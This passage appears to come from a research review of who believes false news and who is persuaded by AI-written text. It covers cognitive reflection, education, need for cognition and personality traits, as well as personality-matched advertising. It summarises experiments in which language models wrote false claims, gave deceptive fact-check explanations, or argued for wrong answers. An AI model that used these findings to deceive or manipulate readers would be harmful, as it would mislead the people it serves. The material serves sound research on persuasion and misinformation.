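The results partly support both accounts. Reflective people were much better at telling true headlines from false ones, and this advantage was about the same whether a headline favoured their party or went against it (0.04). But people in general were more likely to call a headline true if it favoured their party, (0.29), and this tendency was stronger among reflective people (0.16). Sultan and colleagues advise caution about this last effect, because it is small and some large studies with representative samples have not found it.

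Some of the disagreement may come from researchers using different kinds of news. *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Reflection and Susceptibility to Misinformation* separates soft news (sensational or human-interest stories) from hard news about policy. Pennycook and Rand's side of the debate had mostly studied soft news, while Kahan's had mostly studied arguments about policy. The researchers reanalysed data from earlier studies and ran two new experiments, one in the United States and one in Greece. In all of them, more reflective people showed more political bias, but only when they judged hard news. More reflective people were also better at telling true news from false for both kinds of news in the reanalysis, but not consistently in the two experiments.

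Experiments on AI persuasion mostly use hard topics, such as taxes, petitions and foreign policy. If the distinction holds up, Pennycook and Rand's headlines are the wrong comparison for many of these experiments, and we should expect reflective participants to be less even-handed than the 2019 results suggest.

Political loyalty can also matter far more than reflection. In *Individual Differences in Belief in Fake News about Election Fraud*, Calvillo, Rutchick and Garcia (2021) surveyed 376 Mechanical Turk workers eight days after the 2020 US presidential election. Their main outcome was belief in nine false headlines about fraud and irregularities in the vote. This belief correlated at .72 with approval of President Trump, .50 with a general tendency to believe in conspiracies, and −.22 with CRT scores. In a model with all the predictors, the coefficient was .52 for Trump approval and −.09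 for reflection.

The coefficient of −.09 may understate the role of reflection. If unreflective people are drawn to conspiracy theories, adjusting for conspiracy belief removes part of reflection's effect from the estimate. Even so, people's views of the president predicted belief in these headlines much better than their scores on the reflection puzzles did. Calvillo and colleagues did not report whether the link between reflection and belief differed between Trump's supporters and opponents, the comparison that would have tested Kahan's account.

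### Education and need for cognition

In the meta-analysis, cognitive reflection was much more strongly associated with discernment than education was. The estimate was 0.66 for reflection and 0.07 for education, and the interval for education starts at zero. More reflective people were also more inclined to call any headline false, while more educated people were slightly more inclined to call any headline true.

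The nine-to-one ratio probably exaggerates the difference between reflection and education. It depends on the units used for each trait, and a step in education may not be equivalent to a step in reflection. Correlations don't depend on units. In both of Pennycook and Rand's studies, education correlated with discernment at .13, about half the figure for the CRT. After adjustment for the other traits, the coefficients for education were .08 and .10.

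Other studies found a weaker link between education and belief in false news, or a slight link in the opposite direction. Calvillo and colleagues found a correlation of only −.06 between having a college degree and believing the false election headlines, which could be due to chance. *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world*, which covered Ireland, Mexico, Spain, Britain and the United States, found that people with more education were very slightly more susceptible (pooled coefficient 0.04), though no country showed a clear effect on its own. All of this is consistent with educated people having a small advantage in some settings and none in others.

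The evidence on need for cognition is thinner and mixed. *Determinants of individuals’ belief in fake news* (Bryanov and Vziatysheva, 2021) reviewed 26 papers, one of which found that, among 294 participants recruited in Germany, people with a high need for cognition rated a made-up news story as less credible and less accurate. But *Science vs. Conspiracy Theory about COVID-19* reports that people with a high need for cognition believed conspiracy posts on social media more. This may be because people who enjoy thinking also enjoy elaborate theories.

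### The Big Five and neuroticism

Neuroticism might predict belief in false news, because an anxious person might cling harder to comforting beliefs and so accept whatever supports them. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) tested this idea, along with many others, in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* They measured 15 traits and had participants judge 80 statements as true or false. In the first study, 274 Americans, split almost equally between Democrats and Republicans, judged political headlines. In the second, 222 people, most of them British, judged statements about COVID-19 vaccines.

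The table shows how the Big Five traits and cognitive reflection each correlated with calling false statements true and with discernment (d′). An asterisk marks correlations that would rarely arise by chance.

| Trait | Calling false items true: politics | Calling false items true: vaccines | Discernment: politics | Discernment: vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.06 | .03 | .03 | −.02 |
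| Conscientiousness | −.09 | .09 | −.05 | −.10 |
| Extraversion | .07 | .07 | −.10 | −.11 |
| Agreeableness | −.16* | −.01 | −.03 | .08 |
| Neuroticism | .10 | .06 | −.02 | −.06 |
| Cognitive reflection | −.19* | −.27* | .30* | .32* |

Agreeableness seemed to protect people against false news in the first study but not in the second. We should expect some results like this by chance, because each study correlated 15 traits with three signal detection measures. About two of those 45 correlations would pass the usual significance test even if no trait mattered. Hubeny and colleagues therefore trusted only results that appeared in both studies, and no Big Five trait met that standard.

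Neuroticism's correlations were consistently close to zero. The researchers had predicted that it would correlate with favouring one's own side, but that correlation was .00 in the first study and .01 in the second. Poor measurement probably doesn't explain this, because the 30-item questionnaire had six items per trait and its neuroticism scale had a reliability of about .90, far higher than could be expected from a two-item scale.

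The studies were too small to rule out a weak link, though. The average of the two correlations between neuroticism and calling false items true, weighted by sample size, is about .08 (95% confidence interval roughly −.01 to .17). People high in neuroticism may be slightly more likely to believe false news, but even a correlation of .17 would account for less than 3% of the variation.

Earlier studies of personality have conflicting results. One study reviewed by Hubeny and colleagues found better discernment among people high in agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, while another found only that extraverts did worse. *Science vs. Conspiracy Theory about COVID-19* describes the findings on neuroticism and belief in conspiracy theories as inconsistent, although it cites one comprehensive study that found a positive link. Believing that secret groups run the world is also different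 from believing a headline, and could be more closely tied to worry.

Hubeny and colleagues also found that people differed greatly in how readily they called any statement true. This threshold was important in explaining who believed false statements, especially political ones, but none of the 15 traits reliably predicted it. That should lower expectations for how well any list of traits can predict belief in false news.

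### When AI invents the claim

Early evidence suggested that AI might be better than people at making false information believable. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, compared tweets by people with tweets by GPT-3. Participants rated GPT-3's false tweets as more accurate than those written by humans, according to Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024) in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*.

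Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha got the opposite result with GPT-4. They showed 988 Americans 20 false statements about COVID-19, ten by humans and ten by the model, without revealing that all of them were false or that AI had written some of them. Participants rated 49.6% of the human statements as accurate, compared with 36.3% of the AI ones. Willingness to share was just under 12% for both kinds.

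The researchers suggest that the difference from the earlier study might come from the format, since human tweets can contain mistakes that give them away, whereas news items usually don't. The way they collected the statements seems at least as good an explanation. The human ones came from fact-checking websites and an earlier study, and fact-checkers tend to pick claims that are already spreading. The AI ones came from a single short prompt asking GPT-4 for an incorrect statement about COVID-19. GPT-4 wrote, for example, that the virus spreads only in cold weather or in places with low humidity. Comparing a model's first attempts with false claims that had already spread among people is a weak test of how well AI can write.

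Reflection had a small effect in the expected direction. Each additional standard deviation of CRT score was associated with a drop of 0.07 standard deviations in how accurate people thought the false statements were. The effect of age was about twice as large, with older people believing the statements less. Bashardoust and colleagues fitted separate models for the human-written and AI-written statements but did not report testing whether the effect of reflection differed between them.

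The study also contained no true statements, so it could not measure discernment. Participants with higher CRT scores might have been better at spotting false claims, or they might have doubted everything more. The meta-analysis gives reason to suspect both. Selection may also have made any effect of reflection harder to see. Of 3,610 people recruited, only 1,185 finished the survey and passed its attention checks, and the researchers then removed almost 200 more for admitting that they had answered at random or looked things up. Careless people probably also do badly on the CRT, so the remaining 988 may have had a narrower range of scores than the public.

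*Profiling misinformation susceptibility* (Kyrychenko et al., 2025), a much larger study, confounds AI authorship with falsehood in a different way. It analysed the answers of more than 66,000 people in 24 countries to the Misinformation Susceptibility Test, which asks people to sort headlines into real and fake. People with less education did worse, as did younger and more conservative people. The test's developers used GPT-2, a forerunner of GPT-3, to write the false headlines and took the true ones from real news sources.

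AI wrote all the false headlines in this test, and people wrote all the true ones. The result for education therefore concerns AI-written falsehoods, which is unusual in this literature, but the test cannot show whether authorship matters. A participant who could recognize AI-written text could score well without knowing anything about the news.

### When AI rewrites the same story

Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, avoided both problems by using a human version and an AI version of each story. They chose true and false news items about the Russia-Ukraine war, then gave each headline to GPT-4o and asked for a short item with a similar title, some more detail and a picture.

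In May and June 2025, 27,227 people in 27 European countries took part, about 1,000 in each. They came from online panels, with quotas for age, gender, education and region. Each person saw four items written by humans and four by AI, with two true and two false in each set. Nobody saw both versions of the same story. After each item, participants rated how real it seemed on a scale from 1 to 4, and how likely they were to share it.

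Belief ratings averaged 2.15 for false news and 2.60 for true news. Participants thought that 34% of the false items were mostly or completely real, compared with 57% of the true ones. Whether AI or a human wrote the item made much less difference. AI items averaged 2.40 and human items 2.34, a gap of 0.06, compared with 0.45 between true and false items. For sharing, the averages were 1.86 for AI items and 1.84 for human items.

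The averages for the four kinds of item are more informative because they show whether AI made it harder to tell true from false. These figures are for the countries that don't border Russia or Ukraine, and those for bordering countries were very similar.

| | Human version | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| True news | 2.57 | 2.64 |
| False news | 2.14 | 2.19 |
| Discernment (true minus false) | 0.43 | 0.45 |

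AI made true and false stories slightly more believable by about the same amount, so readers' ability to tell them apart hardly changed. Together with the COVID-19 study, this suggests that readers care more about what an item claims than about whether a person or a machine worded it. People believed false claims invented by GPT-4 less than human ones, but the difference almost disappeared when GPT-4o retold existing claims. The topics and models also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

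In Stefkovics and Gere's subgroup analysis, people with higher CRT scores distinguished true from false news more clearly. People with more education rated true news higher and false news lower. Older people were better at telling the two apart than younger people, and men were better than women. But every subgroup reacted almost the same way to the AI and human versions.

The result for education conflicts with the American meta-analysis. Education may matter more in Europe, or for news about a foreign war. The conflict could also come from how the effects were estimated. Sultan and colleagues estimated the effects of education and reflection on discernment together, so their estimate for education leaves out anything reflection could explain. Stefkovics and Gere present the results for each trait separately. If they also tested the traits one at a time, their estimate for education would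 include some of the effect of reflection, because educated people score a little higher on the CRT.

The tiny difference in belief between AI and human news is less certain than its standard error suggests. In the main statistical model, the AI version raised belief by 0.08 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.01. That error is small because there were so many participants, but the model allows for differences between people and between countries, not between stories. The pool had only 24 items, all on one subject. Testing another 27,000 people would reveal little about how readers would react to other stories or to text from a better model. GPT-4o is now an old model, and it was given only a simple instruction.

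Two features of the materials also make it hard to draw conclusions about AI-written text in particular. The AI items came with AI-generated pictures, while the human items had photographs, so the comparison covers text and image together. The researchers also prepared everything in English, and participants outside the English-speaking countries read local experts' translations of GPT-4o's text, which could easily have removed differences in style.

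### Who rates an item as true, and whose belief it changed

All of these studies measured how true an item seemed to people who had just read it. Such a rating combines what a person already believed with any effect of the item itself. For example, one of the AI statements in the COVID-19 study was that the vaccine causes infertility. Some participants who rated it as accurate may have already believed it, while others may have been persuaded by reading it.

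These studies had no control group that answered without reading the items, so we can't tell from the correlation between CRT scores and belief in false news whether reflective people are harder to persuade. They might resist a false text because they notice gaps in its argument. They might also change their beliefs more than others do, since they start with less belief in the claim and can follow a complicated argument for it. Headlines are a poor test of either idea because they contain hardly any argument.

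Stefkovics and Gere randomised which version of a story each person saw, so their subgroup results are evidence about moderation, but only of the difference between AI and human versions. Both versions of a false story might have persuaded unreflective readers far more than reflective ones. If the two versions were equally persuasive within each subgroup, the difference between them would still have been close to zero.

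## Do these traits predict whose beliefs AI-written text changes?

Three experiments measured at least one of these traits and recorded how people's answers changed after an AI argued with them. One used the cognitive reflection test (CRT), one measured need for cognition and one measured the Big Five. Only the CRT experiment randomised what the AI argued in a way that makes it possible to estimate moderation. In the other two, everyone received advice, so the results can only show whether a trait predicts who changed their answer after being advised.

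### Cognitive reflection and deceptive explanations

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI fact-checker could mislead people. They recruited 1,192 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI and could revise their answer.

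About half the participants rated news headlines and the rest rated trivia. Within each group, about half saw only a label, "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", and the others saw the label with an explanation by GPT-3. Half of the feedback was deceptive, calling a true statement false or a false one true. For example, one false headline said that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza", and GPT-3's deceptive explanation was that the organisation was launching a nationwide bus tour to publicise an abortion campaign.

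The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), focuses on the 589 people who rated headlines. The table shows their average ratings after the feedback, calculated from the regression coefficients.

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Deceptive label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
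| Honest explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

For false headlines, a deceptive label raised belief by 0.71 points compared with an honest label. With explanations, the difference was 1.03 points, so explanations added 0.32. People who read deceptive explanations rated false headlines as more credible than true ones.

Every group received feedback, so these effects are differences between deceptive and honest feedback. If honest feedback moved people's beliefs in the opposite direction, these differences are larger than the effect of deceptive feedback compared with none.

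To test for moderation, Danry and colleagues added CRT scores to the model, along with every interaction. The scores were in standard deviations from the average, so the effect that explanations added for false headlines becomes:

added effect = 0.32 + 0.13 × CRT

The 0.13 has a standard error of 0.09 and a p-value of .15, so it isn't statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval is:

0.13 ± 1.96 × 0.09 = −0.05 to 0.31

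The top of this interval is almost as large as the added effect. If the true figure were 0.31, explanations would add 0.63 points for someone one standard deviation above the average CRT score and almost nothing for someone one standard deviation below. If it were −0.05, they would add 0.27 points for the high scorer and 0.37 for the low scorer. The experiment therefore did not detect moderation, but it did not rule it out either. Ruling it out would require showing that the whole interval falls within a range too small to matter. The interval does make it unlikely that explanations add much less for people who are more reflective.

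The data are more informative about the whole effect of a deceptive explanation. With labels alone, each standard deviation of CRT score changed the effect of deception on false headlines by −0.10 points (−0.24 to 0.04). With explanations, the change was −0.10 + 0.13 = 0.03. The paper gives no standard error for this sum, but 300 people read explanations and 289 saw only labels, so it should be close to the standard error of 0.07 for labels, which gives an interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.17. The average effect was 1.03 points, so someone one standard deviation above average on the CRT would have moved by between 0.92 and 1.20 points, which means that measured reflection made little difference to how far people followed a deceptive explanation.

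All four interactions between deception and CRT have opposite signs in the headline and trivia data, as tends to happen with noise. For true and false headlines alike, more reflective people were slightly less misled by deceptive labels and slightly more misled by deceptive explanations. (Both versions of the paper omit the minus sign from one true-headline coefficient in the text, but the table includes it.) That pattern would make sense if people who think carefully could dismiss a bare assertion but followed an argument further, but the trivia data show the reverse.

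Another problem is that twenty ratings from one person resemble each other, so they carry less information than twenty ratings from different people. According to the methods section, the model assumes independent errors, which would make the intervals too narrow. But according to a note under the results table, the standard errors allow for repeated ratings by the same person and of the same headline. The table is consistent with the note. If the roughly 2,250 ratings of false headlines from people who saw only labels were independent, the standard error of the 0.71 would be about 0.05, but the table gives 0.10. The intervals may still be slightly too narrow, because this correction works less well with few headlines, and only 11 of the 28 were false.

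The measurement of reflection was weak. Participants answered three problems drawn at random from a longer version of the CRT, so people with the same score had not necessarily solved equally hard problems. If a three-item score had a reliability of .62, the estimated moderation would be only 79% of its true size. Participants also took the test after the 20 rounds of feedback, which could have tired them or made them wary. This created a risk of post-treatment bias, the error that can arise when the treatment changes the moderator.

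After an honest label, the gap between ratings of true and false headlines was 1.94 points, and it changed by only 0.01 points with each standard deviation of CRT score. Danry and colleagues suggest that an AI presented as a fact-checker might override the usual link between reflection and discernment. But an honest label gives everyone the right answer, so reflection can add little. Participants also rated every headline before the feedback, but the CRT model omits those ratings. They could show whether the usual link existed in this sample, and including them would probably have narrowed the intervals.

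### Trust, knowledge and logic

Trust in the AI was a much stronger moderator than reflection. The effect of a deceptive label on false headlines was 0.35 points larger (0.25 to 0.45) for each additional standard deviation of trust. But participants reported their trust at the end, after deciding 20 times whether to follow the AI. Someone who had followed it repeatedly had a reason to call it trustworthy, so the persuasion may have caused some of the trust.

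People who said they knew more about a headline's topic were more affected by deceptive explanations. Each standard deviation of claimed knowledge increased the added effect of explanations for false headlines by 0.18 points (0.02 to 0.34). Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as the reason. This result needs replication because the interval barely excludes zero, the paper tests many interactions, and the estimate for trivia was −0.16.

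The paper puts more weight on the logic of the explanations. An explanation is logically valid if the conclusion would follow from it, even if the explanation is false. For false headlines, deceptive feedback raised belief by 0.35 points less when the explanation was invalid (0.08 to 0.62), and the researchers conclude that teaching people to spot bad logic could protect them. However, each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so this result compares four false headlines that had valid explanations with seven others that had invalid ones. The seven include headlines about Dick Cheney's hanging at Guantánamo Bay and Anthony Fauci's Nobel Peace Prize, which would be hard to believe with any explanation. A better test would give the same headline a valid explanation for some readers and an invalid one for others.

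### Need for cognition and an AI advisor

Jones and colleagues measured need for cognition in the first three of their four experiments, with 671 psychology undergraduates. The students first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. Students in the first experiment got only 49% of the questions right.

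Each student then received advice on five of the questions. The advice was usually a conversation of up to five minutes with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to make false claims. On the fifth question, the advisor always argued against the student's original answer. In the third experiment, about half the students got a one-line hint instead of a conversation.

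The advice often changed students' answers. In the first experiment, 79% switched to the advisor's answer on the last question. In the third, which used questions students had answered correctly and confidently, 42% switched after a conversation and 17% after a hint.

At the end, the students filled in a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion, and one of its ten subscales measures need for cognition. Within each experiment, the total score was only weakly and inconsistently related to persuasion. When Jones and colleagues pooled the three experiments, the total score predicted persuasion more reliably, and need for cognition accounted for most of that relationship. Each additional standard deviation of need for cognition was associated with a 3.9-point drop in the percentage of persuasion attempts that succeeded (p = .005, which implies a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 6.6 points).

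With ten subscales, one could have a low p-value by chance. Multiplying the p-value by ten, a simple and strict correction, gives .05, which is borderline. The evidence is stronger for change in confidence. Students moved 3.6 points less towards the advisor's answer for each standard deviation higher they scored on need for cognition (p < .001, or below .01 after the same correction).

It is harder to tell whether this is moderation, because every student received advice, and students also change their answers without any. Suppose that, without advice, 20% of students with a low need for cognition and 12% of those with a high one would switch answers. If advice added 40 percentage points in both groups, 60% and 52% would switch. The advice would have had the same effect on both groups, but a study of advised students alone would find an eight-point difference, about what Jones and colleagues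 found between students one standard deviation above and below the average.

In place of a control group, the researchers calculated how often people would switch by chance. If c is a student's confidence in the original answer, from 0 to 1, the chance of switching is:

(1 − c) / 2

A student with no confidence would switch half the time, and a completely certain one never would. This baseline is a reasonable check on whether the advisor had any effect. It can't solve the problem with need for cognition, because two equally confident students get the same baseline even if one of them tends to answer carelessly. A group that answered the questions twice without advice would solve it. The third experiment allows a partial test because it assigned conversations and hints at random. If need for cognition protects people from arguments, it should matter more in conversations than with hints, which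 contain no argument.

The timing of the questionnaire is also a concern, because some students filled it in just after learning that they had let an advisor talk them out of correct answers. They might then have described themselves as less fond of hard thinking, which would create a link between low need for cognition and persuasion even if there was none before.

### The Big Five and a fictional flood barrier

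Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, used a topic that nobody could already have an opinion on. They told 407 British adults about StormShield, a flood barrier planned for the fictional city of Harborview. In the scenario, experts had assessed the barrier's risks and recommended setting aside a budget for them, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

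The assistant made the same arguments to everyone, but the researchers varied whether its tone was warm or neutral and whether it explained the arguments in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies. On average, confidence in the experts fell by 7.0 points (4.7 to 9.3), from 67.2 to 60.2. Confidence fell most when the assistant's tone was neutral and its explanations were not tailored to the participant.

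No Big Five trait significantly predicted the fall. The table shows the published estimates converted to standard deviations. A positive number means people with more of the trait moved further from the experts.

| Trait | Extra fall in confidence per standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 1.0 | −1.6 to 3.6 |
| Agreeableness | −0.3 | −3.1 to 2.4 |
| Openness | −0.7 | −3.4 to 2.0 |
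| Conscientiousness | −0.7 | −3.2 to 1.8 |
| Neuroticism | −2.4 | −5.2 to 0.5 |

These intervals are wide compared with the average change of 7.0 points. The estimate for neuroticism is a third the size of that change, and the lower end of its interval is about three quarters the size. Each trait score also came from only two questions. If the neuroticism score had a reliability of .57, as in the earlier example, an estimate of −2.4 would correspond to about −3.1 if the trait were measured without error. The study provides no good evidence that neuroticism matters, but it can't rule out an effect.

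If the neuroticism estimate is real, anxious people were harder to persuade. The assistant was telling people to worry less about floods, and someone who worries a lot may find that unconvincing. The same person might be easier to persuade with a text about a hidden danger, so an estimate from one reassuring message can't be extended to alarming ones.

Of the people who had first approved the budget, 57% rejected it after the conversation. More agreeable people were less likely to end up rejecting it (p = .032), although agreeableness had almost no relationship with the change in confidence. With five traits and two outcomes, there were ten tests. If no trait mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 40%. Agreeableness could also make people reluctant to go against experts or their own earlier decision without making them harder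 to persuade in general.

As in the advisor experiments, everyone talked to an AI that argued for the same side, and participants answered the personality questions afterwards. Yazan and colleagues controlled for the traits but did not test whether the traits changed the effect of warmth or tailoring. The estimates therefore describe who changed their answers, which might include people whose ratings would have changed without the conversation.

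### Prior belief and confidence

A person's confidence in a particular answer predicted switching more consistently than any of these traits. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments, the first three with students and the last with adults from Prolific. In all four, participants who had been more confident were less likely to switch. Each extra 10 points of confidence reduced the odds of successful persuasion by 11% to 24%.

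Confidence can also vary from question to question within the same person, while a trait such as need for cognition presumably stays the same. In the first experiment, the same students averaged 91% confidence on the first four questions they discussed and 21% on the fifth and last. Among those whose advisor had been wrong every time, the advisor succeeded in 35% of its attempts on the fourth question and 61% on the fifth, even though the students had by then seen it make another mistake. Jones and colleagues think the likely reason is that the students were unsure about the fifth question.

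Confidence protected people mainly when their original answer was correct. For them, the predicted success rate fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. For people who had been wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%. In a preliminary survey of the same questions, confidence had a standard deviation of about 26 points. A difference of that size would correspond to a drop of about 14 percentage points for people who were right and 4 for people who were wrong. The corresponding drop for need for cognition was 3.9 points, so it predicted switching about as well as confidence in a wrong answer did, and much less well than confidence in a correct one. This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate models.

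Part of confidence's advantage comes from counting switches, since someone who is almost certain has to move much further to switch. The two outcomes give different impressions of which beliefs were harder to change:

| | First experiment | Third experiment, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence before the last conversation | 21% | 95% |
| Switched to the advisor's answer | 79% | 42% |
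| Average movement towards the advisor's answer | 33 points | 39 points |

The confident students in the third experiment switched answers about half as often as the less confident ones but moved slightly further, partly because they had more room to move on the scale. The experiments also differed in other ways; in the third, for example, the advisor always argued for a wrong answer on the last question. Still, a researcher who wants to compare prior confidence with a trait should report both outcomes. Scoring can't explain why confidence mattered more for people who were right, since people who were wrong could move just as far. Those who were right may have known something that helped them resist, or the advisor may have had worse arguments when defending a wrong answer.

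Prior support for the cause also moderated the effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments. This result is exploratory, but it is better evidence of moderation than a correlation among people who all received advice, because the experiments included control conversations.

The evidence on education is thinner than the evidence on reflection or personality. Neither Danry and colleagues nor Yazan and colleagues included education in their models, and the students who completed the need-for-cognition questionnaire were all undergraduates, so their schooling hardly varied. Goldstein and colleagues' propaganda experiment found similar effects across demographic groups, which makes very large differences by education less likely, but it doesn't provide an estimate for education comparable to those for the other traits.

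### The estimates side by side

The intervals below come from published standard errors or p-values. Estimates are per standard deviation of the trait, except those for confidence. Only the rows for Danry and colleagues estimate how much a trait changed the effect of a randomised treatment.

| Study | Text or dialogue | Trait | When measured | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues | Deceptive label, false headlines | Cognitive reflection | After | −0.10 points, on an effect of 0.71 | −0.24 to 0.04 |
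| Danry and colleagues | Added effect of explanations, false headlines | Cognitive reflection | After | 0.13 points, on an effect of 0.32 | −0.05 to 0.31 |
| Danry and colleagues | Deceptive label, false headlines | Trust in the AI | After | 0.35 points, on an effect of 0.81 | 0.25 to 0.45 |
| Jones and colleagues | Dialogue or one-line hint | Need for cognition | After | −3.9 percentage points in success rate | −6.6 to −1.2 |
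| Jones and colleagues | Dialogue or one-line hint | Confidence in the original answer | Before | Odds of success multiplied by 0.82 per 10 points | 0.74 to 0.91 |
| Yazan and colleagues | Dialogue | Neuroticism | After | −2.4 points, on an average change of 7.0 | −5.2 to 0.5 |
| Yazan and colleagues | Dialogue | Other four Big Five traits | After | Between −0.7 and 1.0 points | Widest: −3.4 to 2.0 |

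## Does AI text written to suit a reader's personality persuade more?

In the experiments so far, researchers compared how readers with different traits responded to much the same arguments. Message matching instead gives each kind of reader a different version of the text. A trait could matter for matching even if it doesn't moderate the effect of any single text. For example, anxious and calm people might both move 5 points after reading the same article, but for different reasons, and each group might move further if its version focused on the reason that persuaded that group.

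### The crossed design

To test matching for neuroticism, researchers would measure the trait and then write two texts arguing for the same claim, such as that every home should have a carbon monoxide alarm. The text for high scorers might describe lying awake worrying about a leak, while the text for low scorers might present the alarm as a cheap and sensible purchase. Researchers would randomly assign half of each group to each text. The table uses invented results to show the average rise in belief compared with people who read nothing.

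| | Text for high scorers | Text for low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 9 | 4 |
| Low scorers | 7 | 6 |

In the model from the first section, let T be 1 for the text for high scorers and 0 for the other text. The interaction is then:

d = (9 − 4) − (7 − 6) = 4

This is a matching effect, because the advantage of one text over the other depends on the reader. If the low scorers had instead moved 8 points with the text for high scorers and 3 points with their own, the gap would be 5 points in both groups, d would be zero, and the text for high scorers would be more persuasive for everyone. A researcher who tested only anxious people would see shifts of 9 and 4 points in both cases, and could wrongly conclude that a text persuaded them more because it matched their personality.

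Even a real matching effect doesn't guarantee that tailoring is worthwhile. If the groups are the same size, giving everyone the text written for them produces an average rise of 7.5 points, compared with 5.5 if everyone gets the wrong one. But giving everyone the text for high scorers produces a rise of 8. Tailoring beats giving everyone the better text only if each group is persuaded more by its own version. A good untailored text might beat both, so a full test needs to include one.

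Xu, Zhou and Zhao ran into this problem in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (2026). In their first study, 189 Chinese adults compared pairs of GPT-4 messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination, written for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. Only one of the four combinations of topic and trait showed matching: conscientious people preferred the vaccine message written for them more strongly than others did. Participants overall preferred the low-openness messages for both topics. The low-openness smartwatch advert mentioned health data, calls and payments, while the high-openness one called the watch a creative extension of the wearer's individuality. The practical advert probably gave most people better reasons to buy a watch. When Xu and colleagues told the model which core features to include, matching effects appeared more consistently.

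### Adverts matched to the Big Five

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed results by trait, from seven experiments with 1,788 people in total. In most of them, GPT-3 or ChatGPT wrote adverts for people high or low in a trait. For extraversion, for example, the prompt asked for an iPhone advert for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" or "reserved and quiet".

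For the first three columns below, participants saw both adverts and rated which was more effective. For the last, they rated the high-end adverts one at a time. Each figure is the rise in preference for the matching advert, in standard deviations, for each one-standard-deviation rise in the trait. An asterisk marks statistically significant results.

| Trait | iPhone, 120 people | iPhone, 471 people | Nike trainers, 192 people | iPhone, one at a time, 192 people |
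|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .36* | .16* | .19* | .24* |
| Conscientiousness | .29* | .20* | .08 | Not analysed |
| Extraversion | .40* | .29* | .19* | .35* |
| Agreeableness | −.17 | .00 | .00 | Not analysed |
| Neuroticism | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Matz and colleagues left out neuroticism because they expected a message written for emotionally stable people to appeal to anxious people too. They could still have tested neuroticism, because their analysis looked at whether preference changed with the trait. A text that everyone liked would have raised the average preference without creating such a trend.

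Language models can adapt at least their vocabulary to a reader's neuroticism. In *The Dark Patterns of Personalized Persuasion in Large Language Models*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Płudowski and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to write arguments to persuade people with different personalities, and found more anxiety-related words in those meant for readers high in neuroticism. The researchers didn't test the arguments on readers, so their study can't show whether such words persuade anxious people or put them off.

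One of the seven experiments used the crossed design for extraversion. Matz and colleagues randomly gave each of 320 people an iPhone advert written for either extraverts or introverts. People rated the advert as more effective when it matched their personality (an interaction of 0.25 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.47). Matching made no clear difference to how much they would pay for the phone (0.04, −0.19 to 0.27).

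The last experiment compared tailored adverts with generic ones. ChatGPT wrote an advert for each of 297 people based on their most extreme trait, using personality scores from an earlier study. For a weekend in Rome, people who saw a tailored advert first rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who saw a generic one first, and said they would pay $117 more. For trainers, the differences were 0.17 points and $5, both small enough to be due to chance. Nobody saw an advert tailored to someone else, so the tailored Rome adverts may have done better because they were better adverts in general, not because they matched the reader's personality. The generic advert printed in the paper is shorter and blander than the tailored examples beside it.

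### Political adverts matched to openness

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested only openness, in four experiments with British adults. Participants rated the persuasiveness of ten political adverts from 1 to 5. For each person and advert, the researchers calculated a mismatch score:

mismatch = |openness of the person − openness of the advert|

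The person's and the advert's openness scores are both in standard deviations, and the advert's score came from a language model trained to predict which readers a text would attract. The analysis also included each score separately, so the general appeal of some adverts could not be mistaken for an effect of matching.

In the two experiments with real Facebook adverts, each extra standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 and 0.08 points. The adverts may have differed in topic as well as tone, so these results could reflect what open people care about. The other two experiments used AI to rewrite the same adverts for high or low openness and showed each person one version at random. The effect was smaller, at 0.01 points for GPT-3, which narrowly missed significance, and 0.03 for ChatGPT. These are better estimates of the effect of rewording, although there was no untailored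 version for comparison.

Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter at scale. In a simulation, removing a typical mismatch between advert and personality meant that another 2,490 of every 100,000 people counted as persuaded, which required only that they rate an advert above the midpoint of the persuasiveness scale. That doesn't show that they would change their minds or their votes.

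Telling people about the tailoring doesn't seem to stop it working. In one of their experiments, Matz and colleagues told some participants that AI had written the adverts for particular personalities, and this made no significant difference to the matching effects. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for pop-up warnings on political adverts.

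### Tailoring to demographics and politics

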